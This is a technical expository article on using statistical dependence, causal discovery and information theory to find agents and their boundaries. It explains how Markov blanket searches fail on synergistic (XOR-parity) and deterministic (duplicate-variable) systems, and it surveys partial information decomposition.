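# Identifying agents and their boundaries from statistics when dependencies are synergistic

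## How statistics are used to find agents

In biology, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is broadly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually towards some goal. Most theories of agents start with an agent that has already been identified, such as a firm in economics or a cell in biology. Several research programmes instead use measurements to identify which parts of a system make up an agent and where the boundary lies between the agent and its environment.

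The measurements can be thought of as a table with one row per moment and one unlabelled column per quantity, such as the position of a switch, the temperature of a room or the noise of traffic outside. The task is to say which columns form an agent and where it ends. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, imagine visitors to an exoplanet who must pick out the living things from a survey, with little idea of what life there looks like. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, approach the problem from AI safety, where researchers analysing a machine-learning system often just assume which part of it is the agent, and a wrong assumption can spoil the analysis.

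Nearly all the proposals rest on one kind of evidence, namely which columns are independent of which others.

### Measuring dependence

The entropy of a variable measures, in bits, how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

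$$I(X;Z) = H(X) + H(Z) - H(X,Z)$$

The mutual information between two variables is zero exactly when they are independent. For example, let X be a fair coin flip and let Z copy X with an error one time in ten. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has an entropy of 1.469 bits, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits.

Now add a third column, Y, which copies Z with the same error rate. X and Y agree 82 per cent of the time and share 0.320 bits. But all of that runs through Z. For someone who already knows Z, learning X does nothing to improve a guess about Y. X and Y are then conditionally independent given Z, and their conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is zero. The chain rule, which Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, use to split up the information that several variables carry, ties these quantities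 together:

$$I(X,Z;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y \mid Z)$$

Here it reads 0.531 = 0.531 + 0.

### From dependence to causes

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which variable influences which. A causal graph adds the direction. It has one node per variable, an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and no cycles. Agents and their surroundings do influence each other in cycles, so the graph usually gives each variable a separate node for each time step, which removes the cycles. The example so far is a chain, X → Z → Y.

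Suppose instead that Z is the fair coin and that X and Y each copy it with a 10 per cent error. Or suppose that Y is the fair coin and the copying runs backwards, from Y to Z to X. All three mechanisms produce the same frequency in every row of the table. In general, the chain, the reversed chain and the fork X ← Z → Y imply the same single independence, that of X and Y given Z, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. No set of independence tests can therefore distinguish them.

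A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Fixing its value can make those two dependent even if they are otherwise independent. Suppose we toss two fair coins, F and G, and a bell B rings if at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but someone who hears the bell and sees tails on F knows that G landed heads. Given B, the coins share 0.189 bits of information on average. No chain or fork produces this pattern, so we can sometimes determine the direction of these arrows from a table alone.

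In other cases one has to intervene, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing it. Setting X to 1 is written do(X = 1). An observer who sees X = 1 should expect Y = 1 with probability 0.82 under all three copying mechanisms, but setting the variables distinguishes the mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Probability of Y = 1 after do(X = 1) | Probability of X = 1 after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
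| X → Z → Y | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| X ← Z → Y | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X ← Z ← Y | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Without interventions, inferring the graph from the table requires assumptions. One is the causal Markov condition, under which each variable is independent, given its direct causes, of everything it does not influence directly or indirectly. This guarantees that a missing connection in the graph shows up as an independence in the data. Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. It can fail when effects cancel. Let Z = 2X + noise and Y = 3Z − 6X + noise, with the two noise terms independent of X and of each other. Raising X by one unit raises Y by six units through Z and lowers it by six directly, so X and Y are independent. An algorithm that deletes a connection wherever it finds an independence will therefore delete the real connection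 between X and Y.

The standard defence of assuming faithfulness is that parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never violate it exactly. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, cite a proof that exact violations have measure zero in linear-Gaussian and discrete systems without hidden causes. They also cite evidence that apparent violations are surprisingly common in finite samples. The defence is weakest for agents, because evolution and engineers do not set an agent's parameters at random.

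### Markov blankets and Markov boundaries

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that makes a chosen part of a system independent of everything else. This definition is easy to satisfy, because all the other columns in the table together form a blanket around any one column. A Markov boundary is a blanket from which no variable can be removed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced both terms in 1988, but many authors write "blanket" when they mean the boundary.

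Someone who has the causal graph can read a variable's blanket directly from it. The blanket consists of the variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables its own arrows reach) and its children's other parents. In the chain X → Z → Y, the blanket of Z is its parent X and its child Y, and the blanket of X is Z alone. The bell example shows why the children's other parents are included. The blanket of coin F contains its child, the bell, and also coin G, because once we know whether the bell rang, G gives further information about F. *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, gives an example with twenty variables, one of which has two parents, two children and two co-parents. Given those six, it is independent of the other thirteen. The causal Markov condition is enough to make this set a blanket, and faithfulness makes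 it a boundary as well.

When we don't have the graph, we have to search the data for the blanket. The Grow-Shrink algorithm does this in two passes. To find the blanket of X in the chain, it starts with an empty candidate set. In this example, it considers Y first.

1. X and Y share 0.320 bits, so Y goes into the set.
2. Given Y, the variable Z still adds 0.211 bits about X, so Z goes in too. The growing pass ends here.
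3. The shrinking pass tests each member against the rest. Given Z, Y adds nothing, so Y drops out.
4. Z on its own still shares 0.531 bits with X, so Z stays.

The result, Z alone, matches the graph. This calculation uses exact values, but a real table gives only estimates, which almost never come out at exactly zero. The algorithm therefore needs a statistical test to decide which estimates to treat as zero, and the tests weaken as the candidate set grows. With ten two-valued columns in the set, a test that counts cases has to divide them among 4,096 cells. Averin and colleagues call the assumption that test decisions are correct "arguably the most practically fragile" of those behind causal discovery.

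A larger problem is that Grow-Shrink starts from a target that somebody chose, whereas finding an agent means working out which group of columns to choose. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives 2ⁿ − 2 as the number of ways to split n variables into a system and an environment, which is 1,048,574 for twenty columns. Each of those groups has a blanket, even if only the trivial one, so having a blanket isn't enough to make a group an agent. Every method therefore needs a further condition, and the three main families of methods use different ones.

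### Three families of method

The free energy principle, a framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes self-organising systems as if they were drawing inferences about their surroundings. Its method for defining boundaries starts from a probability distribution and divides the world's states into four parts. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) models the world as a set of states that change under fixed laws and random noise. It looks for a distribution over those states that stays constant over time, on the ground that a "thing" defined by a changing distribution might last only an instant. It then takes the thing's boundary to be a Markov boundary in that distribution. This gives the blanket partition, in which sensory and active states lie between internal and external states. The paper's question is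 what things must do if they exist, so the partition is more a premise than a discovery, and locating it in measured data takes further work. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the word "blanket" has changed its meaning. Pearl's blanket is a feature of a statistician's model, and treating it as a physical edge in the world requires extra assumptions that the mathematics does not supply.

Causal discovery of agents uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. Passive observations are not enough. Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. The mouse ends up where it meant to go with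 probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, so going right wins the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If an experimenter changes the odds so that the cheese is on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants the cheese will switch to going left. To record such changes, the method adds variables for the rules that govern the ordinary variables. For every pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other responds. From the pattern of responses, it labels the mouse's step as a decision and the cheese as a goal. The proof that the labels are correct assumes, among other things, that agents always choose optimally.

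Individuality measures use a time series to score each candidate grouping. Krakauer and colleagues define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its own future, and they treat individuality as a matter of degree. The simplest score is the mutual information between a group's current state and its state one step later. A column that repeats its last value with a 10 per cent chance of error scores 0.531 bits, and a coin tossed afresh at every step scores zero. Refinements, some of which measure autonomy, also account for the environment.

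Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, applied such a score to a simulated ecosystem of mutating species. They scored a sample of 10,000 combinations of species at each group size and adjusted the scores for group size. Sampling is hard to avoid because thirty coexisting species form 593,775 groups of six. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, close to the point where stable populations disappear, single species scored highest. In the same family of methods, *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) replaces Shannon's averages over many possible histories with algorithmic information, the length of the shortest program that generates a given pattern, and adds interventions.

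### Where the evidence misleads

Marx and colleagues write that faithfulness can fail because of XOR relations (where two variables determine a third only in combination), deterministic functions and cancelling paths. Three small test systems each isolate one of these conditions: the parity system for XOR, the copy system for determinism and the regulator system for cancellation. All three families of methods can be run on these systems.

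Sometimes a method gives a bad answer on one of these systems because its definition of an agent is wrong. Even a perfect search with unlimited data would then return something that fits the definition but is not an agent. "Anything with a Markov blanket" is one such definition.

A variable can have more than one Markov boundary. Pearl proved that the boundary is unique if the distribution obeys a rule called Intersection: if the variable is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X, then it is independent of X and Y together. When the rule fails, two different sets of columns can both meet the definition, and adding rows to the table will not rule out either one.

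In the remaining case, the definition is sound and identifies one set, but the search misses it. Boege (2025) points out in *On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence* that the correctness proof for IAMB, a descendant of Grow-Shrink, relies on another rule, Composition. Under this rule, independence from each of two variables implies independence from the pair. When two columns are informative only together, a search that adds one column at a time can stop too early. Testing columns in pairs can fix this, but adding more rows does not.

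## Synergy: dependence visible only in combination

A lamp has a single push button that turns it on if it was off and off if it was on. Let S be the lamp's state now (1 for lit), let E be 1 if somebody presses the button during the next minute, and let S' be the lamp's state afterwards. Then S' = S XOR E, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If S and E are independent fair bits, this is the parity system.

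| S | E | S' | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

Each column alone is a fair coin, with an entropy of 1 bit. Any two columns run through all four combinations equally often, so every pair has an entropy of 2 bits, and the mutual information within each pair is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. But the three columns together also have an entropy of only 2 bits, because any two of them fix the third. The pair (S, E) therefore carries everything there is to know about S':

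$$I(S,E;S') = 2 + 1 - 2 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

By the chain rule, I(S,E;S') = I(E;S') + I(S;S'|E) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit. An observer who sees the lamp lit learns nothing about whether it was lit a minute ago, but one who also knows whether the button was pressed can work it out. The whole bit is synergy, information about S' that S and E carry jointly and neither carries alone.

S' is independent of S and of E separately, but the two together determine it, so Composition fails as badly as it can. Composition still fails when there is noise. Suppose a faulty button leaves the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten. Any two of the variables are still independent, but S and E together carry 0.531 bits about S'. All eight combinations of values now occur, so the failure does not depend on some combinations being impossible. Boege gives a family of such distributions and concludes that no condition on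 which combinations are possible can guarantee Composition, although one such condition does guarantee Intersection.

Jointly Gaussian variables, however, always obey Composition. Two of them are independent exactly when their covariance is zero, and the covariance of a variable with a pair consists of its covariances with the two members. A variable that is independent of each member is therefore independent of the pair. The same argument applies after conditioning on other variables.

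A purely linear-Gaussian analysis therefore cannot show the problem in this form. Fitting such a model to the lamp's data gives three correlations and three partial correlations, all zero, and an analyst would conclude from any number of rows that the columns are unrelated. Continuous data can hide a dependence in the same way if the variables are not *jointly* Gaussian. Marx and colleagues describe a case in which X and Z are independent standard normal variables and Y has a random size but takes its sign from the product XZ. Statistical tests find no dependence between Y and either X or Z alone, but reliably detect the dependence among all three.

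### An empty blanket

With S' as the target and exact probabilities in place of estimates, the Grow-Shrink search goes as follows.

1. The candidate set starts empty. S' and S share 0 bits, so S stays out.
2. S' and E share 0 bits, so E stays out.
3. No other column is left to try, and the growing pass ends with an empty set.
4. The shrinking pass has nothing to remove, so the search returns the empty set.

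The result is the same with S or E as the target. Taken at face value, the output would mean that the lamp has no connection to its button or to its own past.

An empty set does not meet the definition of a Markov blanket for S'. It would require S' to be independent of everything else in the table, but a single test of S' against the pair (S, E) finds a full bit of dependence. Neither column is enough alone, because the button E still adds one bit of information about S' when the earlier state S is known, and S does the same when E is known. Only {S, E} satisfies the definition, and because neither member can be removed, it is also a Markov boundary. The definition is therefore sound, but the search fails to find the one set that satisfies it.

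A backward search would avoid this trap. It starts with every column in the candidate set and only removes columns. It keeps both S and E because each still matters given the other. But in a table of 100 two-valued columns, the first test has to condition on 98 of them at once. Those 98 columns have about 3 × 10²⁹ possible combinations of values, nearly all of which would never occur in the data.

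### Searching in pairs

Marx and colleagues propose something in between. They call three variables an *unfaithful triple* if each pair is independent but the three together are not. In such a triple, any two members become dependent once the third is known. The triple is *minimal* if this dependence remains no matter which other variables one conditions on. S, E and S' form a minimal triple. If a sensor takes a noisy reading of S', then S, E and the reading form an unfaithful triple that is not minimal, because the reading adds no information about S or E once S' is known.

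Marx and colleagues replace faithfulness with *2-adjacency faithfulness* only. Under this assumption, a direct connection between two variables appears either as a dependence that persists whatever else one conditions on, or as a dependence that emerges only together with one further variable from the blanket.

The matching change to Grow-Shrink affects only the growing pass. A column can now enter if the target depends on it given the current set *and one other column*. In the lamp example, S and E still fail the single tests. The algorithm then tests S given E, finds 1 bit of dependence and adds S. It then finds 1 bit for E given S and adds E. The shrinking pass tests each given the other and keeps both. Marx and colleagues prove that the modified search finds the correct blanket under the causal Markov condition, 2-adjacency faithfulness and a further assumption that makes a child's other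 parents detectable. Together, these assumptions are strictly weaker than faithfulness.

### Which of the three is the effect?

Marx and colleagues prove that a minimal unfaithful triple always contains a collider, and that we can't tell which of the three variables is the common effect without further information. XOR is symmetric in its inputs and output, so if S' = S XOR E, then E = S XOR S' and S = S' XOR E. Three causal graphs, each with a different variable as the common effect, therefore fit the table equally well.

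This matters for telling inside from outside. If S' is the common effect, E is a button through which the surroundings act on the lamp. If E is the common effect, S and S' might be two separate lamps that act on E, a detector that lights up when they differ. Both cases produce the same frequencies in every row, so collecting more rows will not show whether E is an input to the system or an output from it.

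The blanket search is unaffected, because each variable's blanket is the other two in all three graphs. So a method can correctly group the columns and still be unable to determine which way influence crosses a boundary between them. Any definition of "inside" that relies on that direction gives several answers for this table.

Reliable time stamps identify S' as the common effect if they show that S and E both came before it, since effects do not precede their causes. A fourth variable can sometimes identify the effect too. Suppose a buzzer sounds when two fair coins land differently and its power is on, and that it does the wrong thing one time in ten. If the power is on half the time, the power and the buzzer share 0.147 bits of information, while the power and the coins share none. Marx and colleagues derive a rule that identifies the buzzer as the common effect from this pattern and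 the matching conditional dependences. The rule works only if the extra variable acts on the effect. If the power had influenced one of the coins instead, the three-way ambiguity would have remained.

### Parity over many variables

The lamp is the smallest example in a family. Let k − 1 columns be independent fair coins, and let the last column be 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Any k − 1 of the k columns then look like independent fair coins, and the rule can be detected only by examining all k together.

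Cryptographers use synergy deliberately to hide information. *Secret Sharing and Shared Information* (Rauh, 2017) describes schemes that distribute a secret so that only authorised groups of people can reconstruct it. To share one secret bit among five people, a dealer gives random bits to four of them and gives the fifth the XOR of those four bits and the secret. All five people together can recover the secret, but any four know nothing about it. Encrypting a bit with a random key used only once is the two-person version, in which one share is the key and the other is the encrypted bit. If two parts of a system encrypt their messages this way, an observer who records the encrypted messages without the key will find that they are independent of the original messages.

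With four columns, the modified Grow-Shrink also returns an empty set, because any three columns are independent and conditioning on only one of them reveals nothing. Larger groups then have to be tested. Marx and colleagues mention an alternative assumption, frugality, under which the causal graph with the fewest connections is chosen, and which may detect such structures. It requires a search over possible causal orderings of the variables, and 100 variables have about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings. They also say that nobody knows how often such dependences occur in real data, though they cite a currency-trading dataset with strong three-way interactions.

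Among 100 columns, the number of groups grows quickly with group size.

| Columns in the group | Number of groups | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 0.005 seconds |
| 3 | 161,700 | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 75 seconds |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 200 days |
| 20 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 17 million years |

Computing time limits the search more than data does. If five of the columns obey an exact parity rule, forty rows are enough to identify them. An unrelated group of five has an even number of ones in all forty rows with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so the chance that any of the 75 million groups does so by accident is below one in 10,000.

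If the parity is exact, the group can be found faster by solving linear equations. Each candidate column has one unknown, whether it belongs to the group, and each row gives one equation in these unknowns (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0). Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to eliminate unknowns, can usually determine all of them from slightly more than 100 rows, whatever the size of the group.

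Noise ruins the shortcut because adding rows also adds their errors. If the target column is wrong one time in ten, the sum of 50 rows is correct with probability 0.500007, barely better than chance. Computer scientists call this problem *learning parity with noise*. According to *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024), the best known algorithm for n columns needs time and data that grow as 2^(n/log n), up to a constant in the exponent. At low error rates η, the best known time is roughly e^(ηn). Cryptographers rely on the problem being hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses the standard assumption that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can recover the hidden group with constant probability once n is large enough.

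*Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) proves that even estimating how many columns take part is as hard as finding them. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists when the group is small but grows slowly with the table. Such an algorithm would have consequences beyond parity, because *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) cites a proof that learning *any* function of k relevant columns from uniformly random examples reduces to learning a noisy parity over k columns.

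A similar gap between data and computation appears when each equation involves only a few of the unknowns. Bangachev (2026) observes in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* that, given unlimited time, twice as many equations as unknowns are enough to tell a hidden rule from random answers. Bangachev improves on the fast algorithms for low noise but leaves open exactly when the problem becomes easy.

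These results describe how the work grows as columns are added, and a table of 100 columns is still manageable. With a 10 per cent error rate, about one random draw of 100 rows in 38,000 contains no errors. An ordinary computer can quickly make repeated draws, solve each by elimination and check the answer against the remaining rows. For 1,000 columns, fewer than one draw in 10⁴⁵ is free of errors. This method also requires the investigator to suspect a parity beforehand. Someone looking for an unknown rule among unlabelled columns generally has to go back to testing groups of columns.

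Standard causal discovery avoids these difficulties by assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure. The PC algorithm starts with a connection between every two variables and deletes the connection between any two that it finds to be independent or conditionally independent. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that the number of tests is exponential in the largest number of connections that any one variable has, which is manageable in sparse graphs. The result is guaranteed to be correct only if faithfulness holds. The lamp's data violate it, so PC deletes every connection after only three tests.

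### How far a single test can be trusted

So far the tests have used exact probabilities. With real data, even testing a single group can be impossible without further assumptions.

A test of conditional independence at the 5 per cent level should report a dependence at most 5 per cent of the time when X and Y are independent given Z, whatever the distribution. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if Z is continuous, any test with this guarantee also has at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting a real dependence, which is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5 per cent of the time.

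*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives an example of a conditional independence that is hard to detect. X and Y are each the sum of the thirtieth decimal digit of a continuous variable Z and an independent noise term. They are independent given Z, but to anyone who doesn't know to look at the thirtieth decimal, they appear strongly dependent and Z appears irrelevant. For any given test and any real conditional dependence, there is a conditional independence hidden in this way that the test cannot distinguish from the dependence.

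The theorem does not apply to the lamp, because the button has only two states. One can split the rows by E and test S against S' in each half. They always match in one half and always differ in the other. The theorem also does not apply to the joint test of S' against the pair (S, E), even for continuous variables, because that test conditions on nothing. Shuffling the S' column shows how much apparent dependence chance alone produces. But the shrinking pass of Grow-Shrink does need conditional tests, and splitting the table works only for small conditioning sets. In a check on simulated data from *CausalProfiler* (2025), a generator of benchmarks for causal methods, the number of tests skipped for lack of data rose with the size of the conditioning set. Overall, 5.4 per cent of the conditional independence tests failed, although the data were built to satisfy the causal Markov condition.

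Shah and Peters replace the impossible test with a more modest one, which predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. This test completely misses the dependence in the lamp example. Given E, the best prediction for both S and S' is ½. The product of the two errors is +¼ if nobody pressed the button and −¼ if somebody did, so it averages zero. A later version, which He and colleagues discuss, weights rows according to Z. Weights of +1 for no press and −1 for a press would recover the dependence, but the user has to choose the right weights.

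Kernel tests, which compare variables through flexible measures of similarity, can detect many more kinds of dependence. According to He and colleagues, their frequent false alarms come from errors in estimating how X and Y each depend on Z, and tuning the test to be more sensitive tends to produce more false alarms. Averin and colleagues note that flexible tests generally need larger samples and more computation, which is a heavy burden when the search runs millions of tests.

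### Dividing information into parts

In the parity system all the information is synergy, but most systems are mixed. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, tries to say how much of each kind there is. It divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts: redundancy R, which each source carries by itself; the unique contributions U₁ and U₂, which only one source carries; and synergy Y, which only the combination carries. With S and E as sources and S' as the target, these parts must satisfy three equations:

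$$I(S;S') = R + U_1$$

$$I(E;S') = R + U_2$$

$$I(S,E;S') = R + U_1 + U_2 + Y$$

For the parity system, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1. If no part can be negative, R, U₁ and U₂ must all be zero, so the synergy must be 1 bit.

Now remove the button and let E be 1 if the power supply holds for the next minute. The lamp stays lit only if it was lit before and the power holds, so S' = S AND E. Each source alone now carries 0.311 bits about S', and together they carry 0.811. The three equations don't determine the four unknowns, because adding any amount to both R and Y and subtracting it from both U₁ and U₂ still satisfies all three. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows how far published measures disagree on this example. The remaining entries follow from the equations.

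| Measure | Redundancy | Unique to each source | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| BROJA, minimum mutual information | 0.311 | 0 | 0.500 |

The data determine that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.189 bits, so there must be at least that much synergy if no part is negative. The disagreement is over whether the 0.311 bits from the lamp's earlier state and the 0.311 bits from the power supply are the *same* information, and no mutual information among these three variables determines that.

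*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches and finds no consensus. Most researchers have tried to settle which is right by listing properties that any good measure of redundancy should have. Several reasonable lists turn out to be self-contradictory, and researchers usually show this with the parity system.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) starts from three properties of ordinary mutual information: (1) no part is negative, (2) redundancy about a pair of facts is the redundancy about the first plus the redundancy about the second given the first, and (3) relabelling or reordering the facts changes nothing. Let the sources be S and E, and the target be the pair (S, S').

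If we start with S, the two sources share no information about it, because E contains none. Once S is known, the source S adds no information about S', so the sources again share none. The total is 0 bits.

If S' is taken first, the sources share 0 bits about it, because neither source alone carries any information about it. Once S' is known, each source determines S completely, so they share 1 bit about S. The total is 1 bit, for the same sources and the same two facts. Any two of the three properties can hold together, so each research group can choose which one to give up.

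The shortage of equations grows with the number of sources. Three sources give 18 parts and 7 equations, and four give 166 parts and 15 equations. In another proof, Matthias and colleagues take all three parity columns as sources and the whole triple as the target. Each source carries 1 bit about a target that contains only 2, so some information must overlap if no part is negative. But any two sources are independent, and it seems natural to require that independent sources share no information about a target consisting of just those two sources. Any two columns determine the third, so the triple is a relabelling of any two columns, and the requirement rules out the overlap that must exist if no part is negative.

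Researchers disagree about what to abandon. Rauh found that modelling a decomposition on secret sharing leads to negative parts, and suggested that Williams and Beer's list of parts might be incomplete. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, go further and argue that the list itself is the problem. They construct two systems whose parts are identical under the list's intended meaning but whose total information differs. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) had already presented such a pair. If this argument is right, no choice of properties can repair the scheme for three or more sources, because the parts do not determine the total.

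*Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) keeps non-negative measures but drops the rule that the information available from at least one source must equal the sum of the separate amounts minus the redundancy. It defines redundancy as the most information one could have about the target without outperforming any single source on any decision problem. This gives definite answers for any number of sources, but the parts no longer add up in the familiar way.

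Kolchinsky's Gaussian results also show that variables can satisfy Composition and still have plenty of synergy. Let A, B and a noise term be independent standard normal variables, and let V be their sum. A and B each carry 0.292 bits about V, and together they carry 0.792, so at least 0.208 bits must be synergy if no part of the decomposition is negative. Kolchinsky's measure puts the synergy at 0.5 bits. Gaussian variables cannot have synergy when neither variable alone carries information about the target, so a search that adds one column at a time still finds both A and B.

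A blanket search only tests whether the joint information is zero, so the dispute over how to divide that information doesn't affect it, but the dispute does affect methods that treat synergy as a sign of a collective. Suppose one group of columns follows the AND rule, and another follows the parity rule with an 18 per cent error rate. The parity group has 0.320 bits of synergy under every non-negative decomposition. The AND group has 0.189 bits under the Hi-Fi measure and 0.500 under BROJA, so which group has more synergy depends on the measure.

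## Determinism and duplicate variables

In the copy system, the lamp no longer has a button, and a pilot light in the hall is on exactly when the lamp is on. S is the lamp's state now, E is the pilot light's state now, and S' is the lamp's state a minute later. Without a button the lamp stays as it is, so S' = S. In a table with one row for each of many such lamps, half of them lit, S = E in every row, and each is a fair bit.

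| S | E | S' | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

S and E each carry 1 bit about S', and together they still carry only 1 bit. By the chain rule,

$$I(S;S' \mid E) = I(S,E;S') - I(E;S') = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Exchanging S and E gives I(E;S'|S) = 0 as well. Someone who can see either the lamp or the pilot light learns nothing more about the lamp's future by looking at the other. If intersection held, these two zeros would imply that S' is independent of the pair, but the pair determines S' completely. The whole bit is redundancy under any decomposition without negative parts, whereas in the parity system it was all synergy.

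### When Intersection holds

Intersection always holds if every combination of values has a positive probability. Suppose that A is independent of X given Y, and of Y given X. Then for any values x and y that can occur together,

$$P(a \mid x) = P(a \mid x,y) = P(a \mid y)$$

If every x can occur with every y, these equations make the probabilities for A the same for every x and y, so X and Y carry no information about A. In the copy system, S = 0 never occurs with E = 1, so the two rows of the table can have different probabilities for S'.

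Boege discusses a weaker condition that is also enough, the Gács–Körner criterion. It uses a graph with a dot for each value of X and each value of Y, and a line between two dots if those values can occur together. The criterion is met if the lines connect all the dots into one piece. For example, suppose X is whether a door is locked and Y is whether it is open. A locked door is never open, so "locked" and "open" have no line between them. But "locked" connects to "closed", "closed" to "unlocked" and "unlocked" to "open", so by the equation above, the probabilities for A are the same along the whole chain. The copy system doesn't meet the criterion because its graph has two separate pieces.

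The criterion can also be written with entropies. Let K be any variable that X determines and Y also determines. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest entropy that K can have:

$$\max_K H(K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(K \mid X) = H(K \mid Y) = 0$$

If this maximum is zero, Intersection holds for X, Y and any third variable A:

$$A \perp X \mid Y \ \text{ and } \ A \perp Y \mid X \ \Rightarrow \ A \perp (X,Y)$$

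where ⊥ means "is independent of". The maximum is zero for the door and 1 bit for S and E. When it is above zero, Intersection may still hold for a particular A, but it fails for at least one, namely K itself.

Two variables can violate the criterion without being copies. Suppose two gauges both show whether a boiler is on, and each also has a warning light for its own battery. Neither gauge's display determines the other's, but each determines whether the boiler is on. If the room's temperature depends on the boiler, either gauge makes the other redundant for predicting the temperature.

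The criterion also has to hold within each setting of the other variables that an analysis conditions on. In the parity system, S and S' are independent, but once the button E is known, each determines the other. A sensor's noisy reading of S' therefore has two Markov boundaries of different sizes, {S'} and {S, E}.

### One variable, many boundaries

Jiang, Aragam and Veitch (2023), in *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality*, give a short proof of Pearl's result that Intersection makes the Markov boundary unique. If a target had two boundaries, it would be independent of each one given the other. Intersection would then make it independent of their unshared members given the shared ones. The shared members would already be a blanket, so at least one of the supposed boundaries would contain removable variables.

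In the copy system, {S} and {E} are both boundaries of S'. Grow-Shrink returns {S} if it considers S first and {E} if it considers E first. Both results satisfy the definition, so the difference does not indicate a search failure.

The number of boundaries grows quickly with the number of duplicates. Suppose there are m independent switches, each with its own pilot light, and the target is the number of switches that are on. A boundary needs one column from each pair, and either will do, so the target has 2ᵐ boundaries, or 1,048,576 for twenty pairs.

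This problem arose in medicine, where researchers kept finding different sets of genes that predicted the same disease equally well. *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (Statnikov and Aliferis, 2010) showed that the distribution itself can cause this, though some researchers had blamed small samples. The paper gives an example with three genes in which {A, C} and {B, C} are both boundaries of the disease, although A and B do not determine each other. Only A and C are directly linked to the disease, so a researcher who found {B, C} would study B instead of A. In data simulated to resemble real gene measurements, the number of equally predictive sets fell as the sample grew, but levelled off in the hundreds above 4,500 samples.

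Their algorithm, TIE*, lists the alternatives. On the copy system it works as follows.

1. A standard search finds one boundary of S', say {S}.
2. TIE* removes S from the table and runs the search again, which returns {E}.
3. It checks whether {E} predicts S' as well as {S} did. Both carry 1 bit, so {E} is a boundary too.
4. With both columns removed, nothing predicts S', and the algorithm stops.

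In one simulation, TIE* found all 72 boundaries in tables of 30 and of 1,000 columns. A simpler method, which discards every column of a boundary before looking for the next, found only one, because all 72 had a column in common. In *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) developed TIE* into a family of algorithms and compared it with 26 others on 15 datasets. However, TIE* can still fail when dependencies are synergistic if the search inside it adds one column at a time. When there are a million boundaries, a complete list of them is also little help in deciding where an agent ends.

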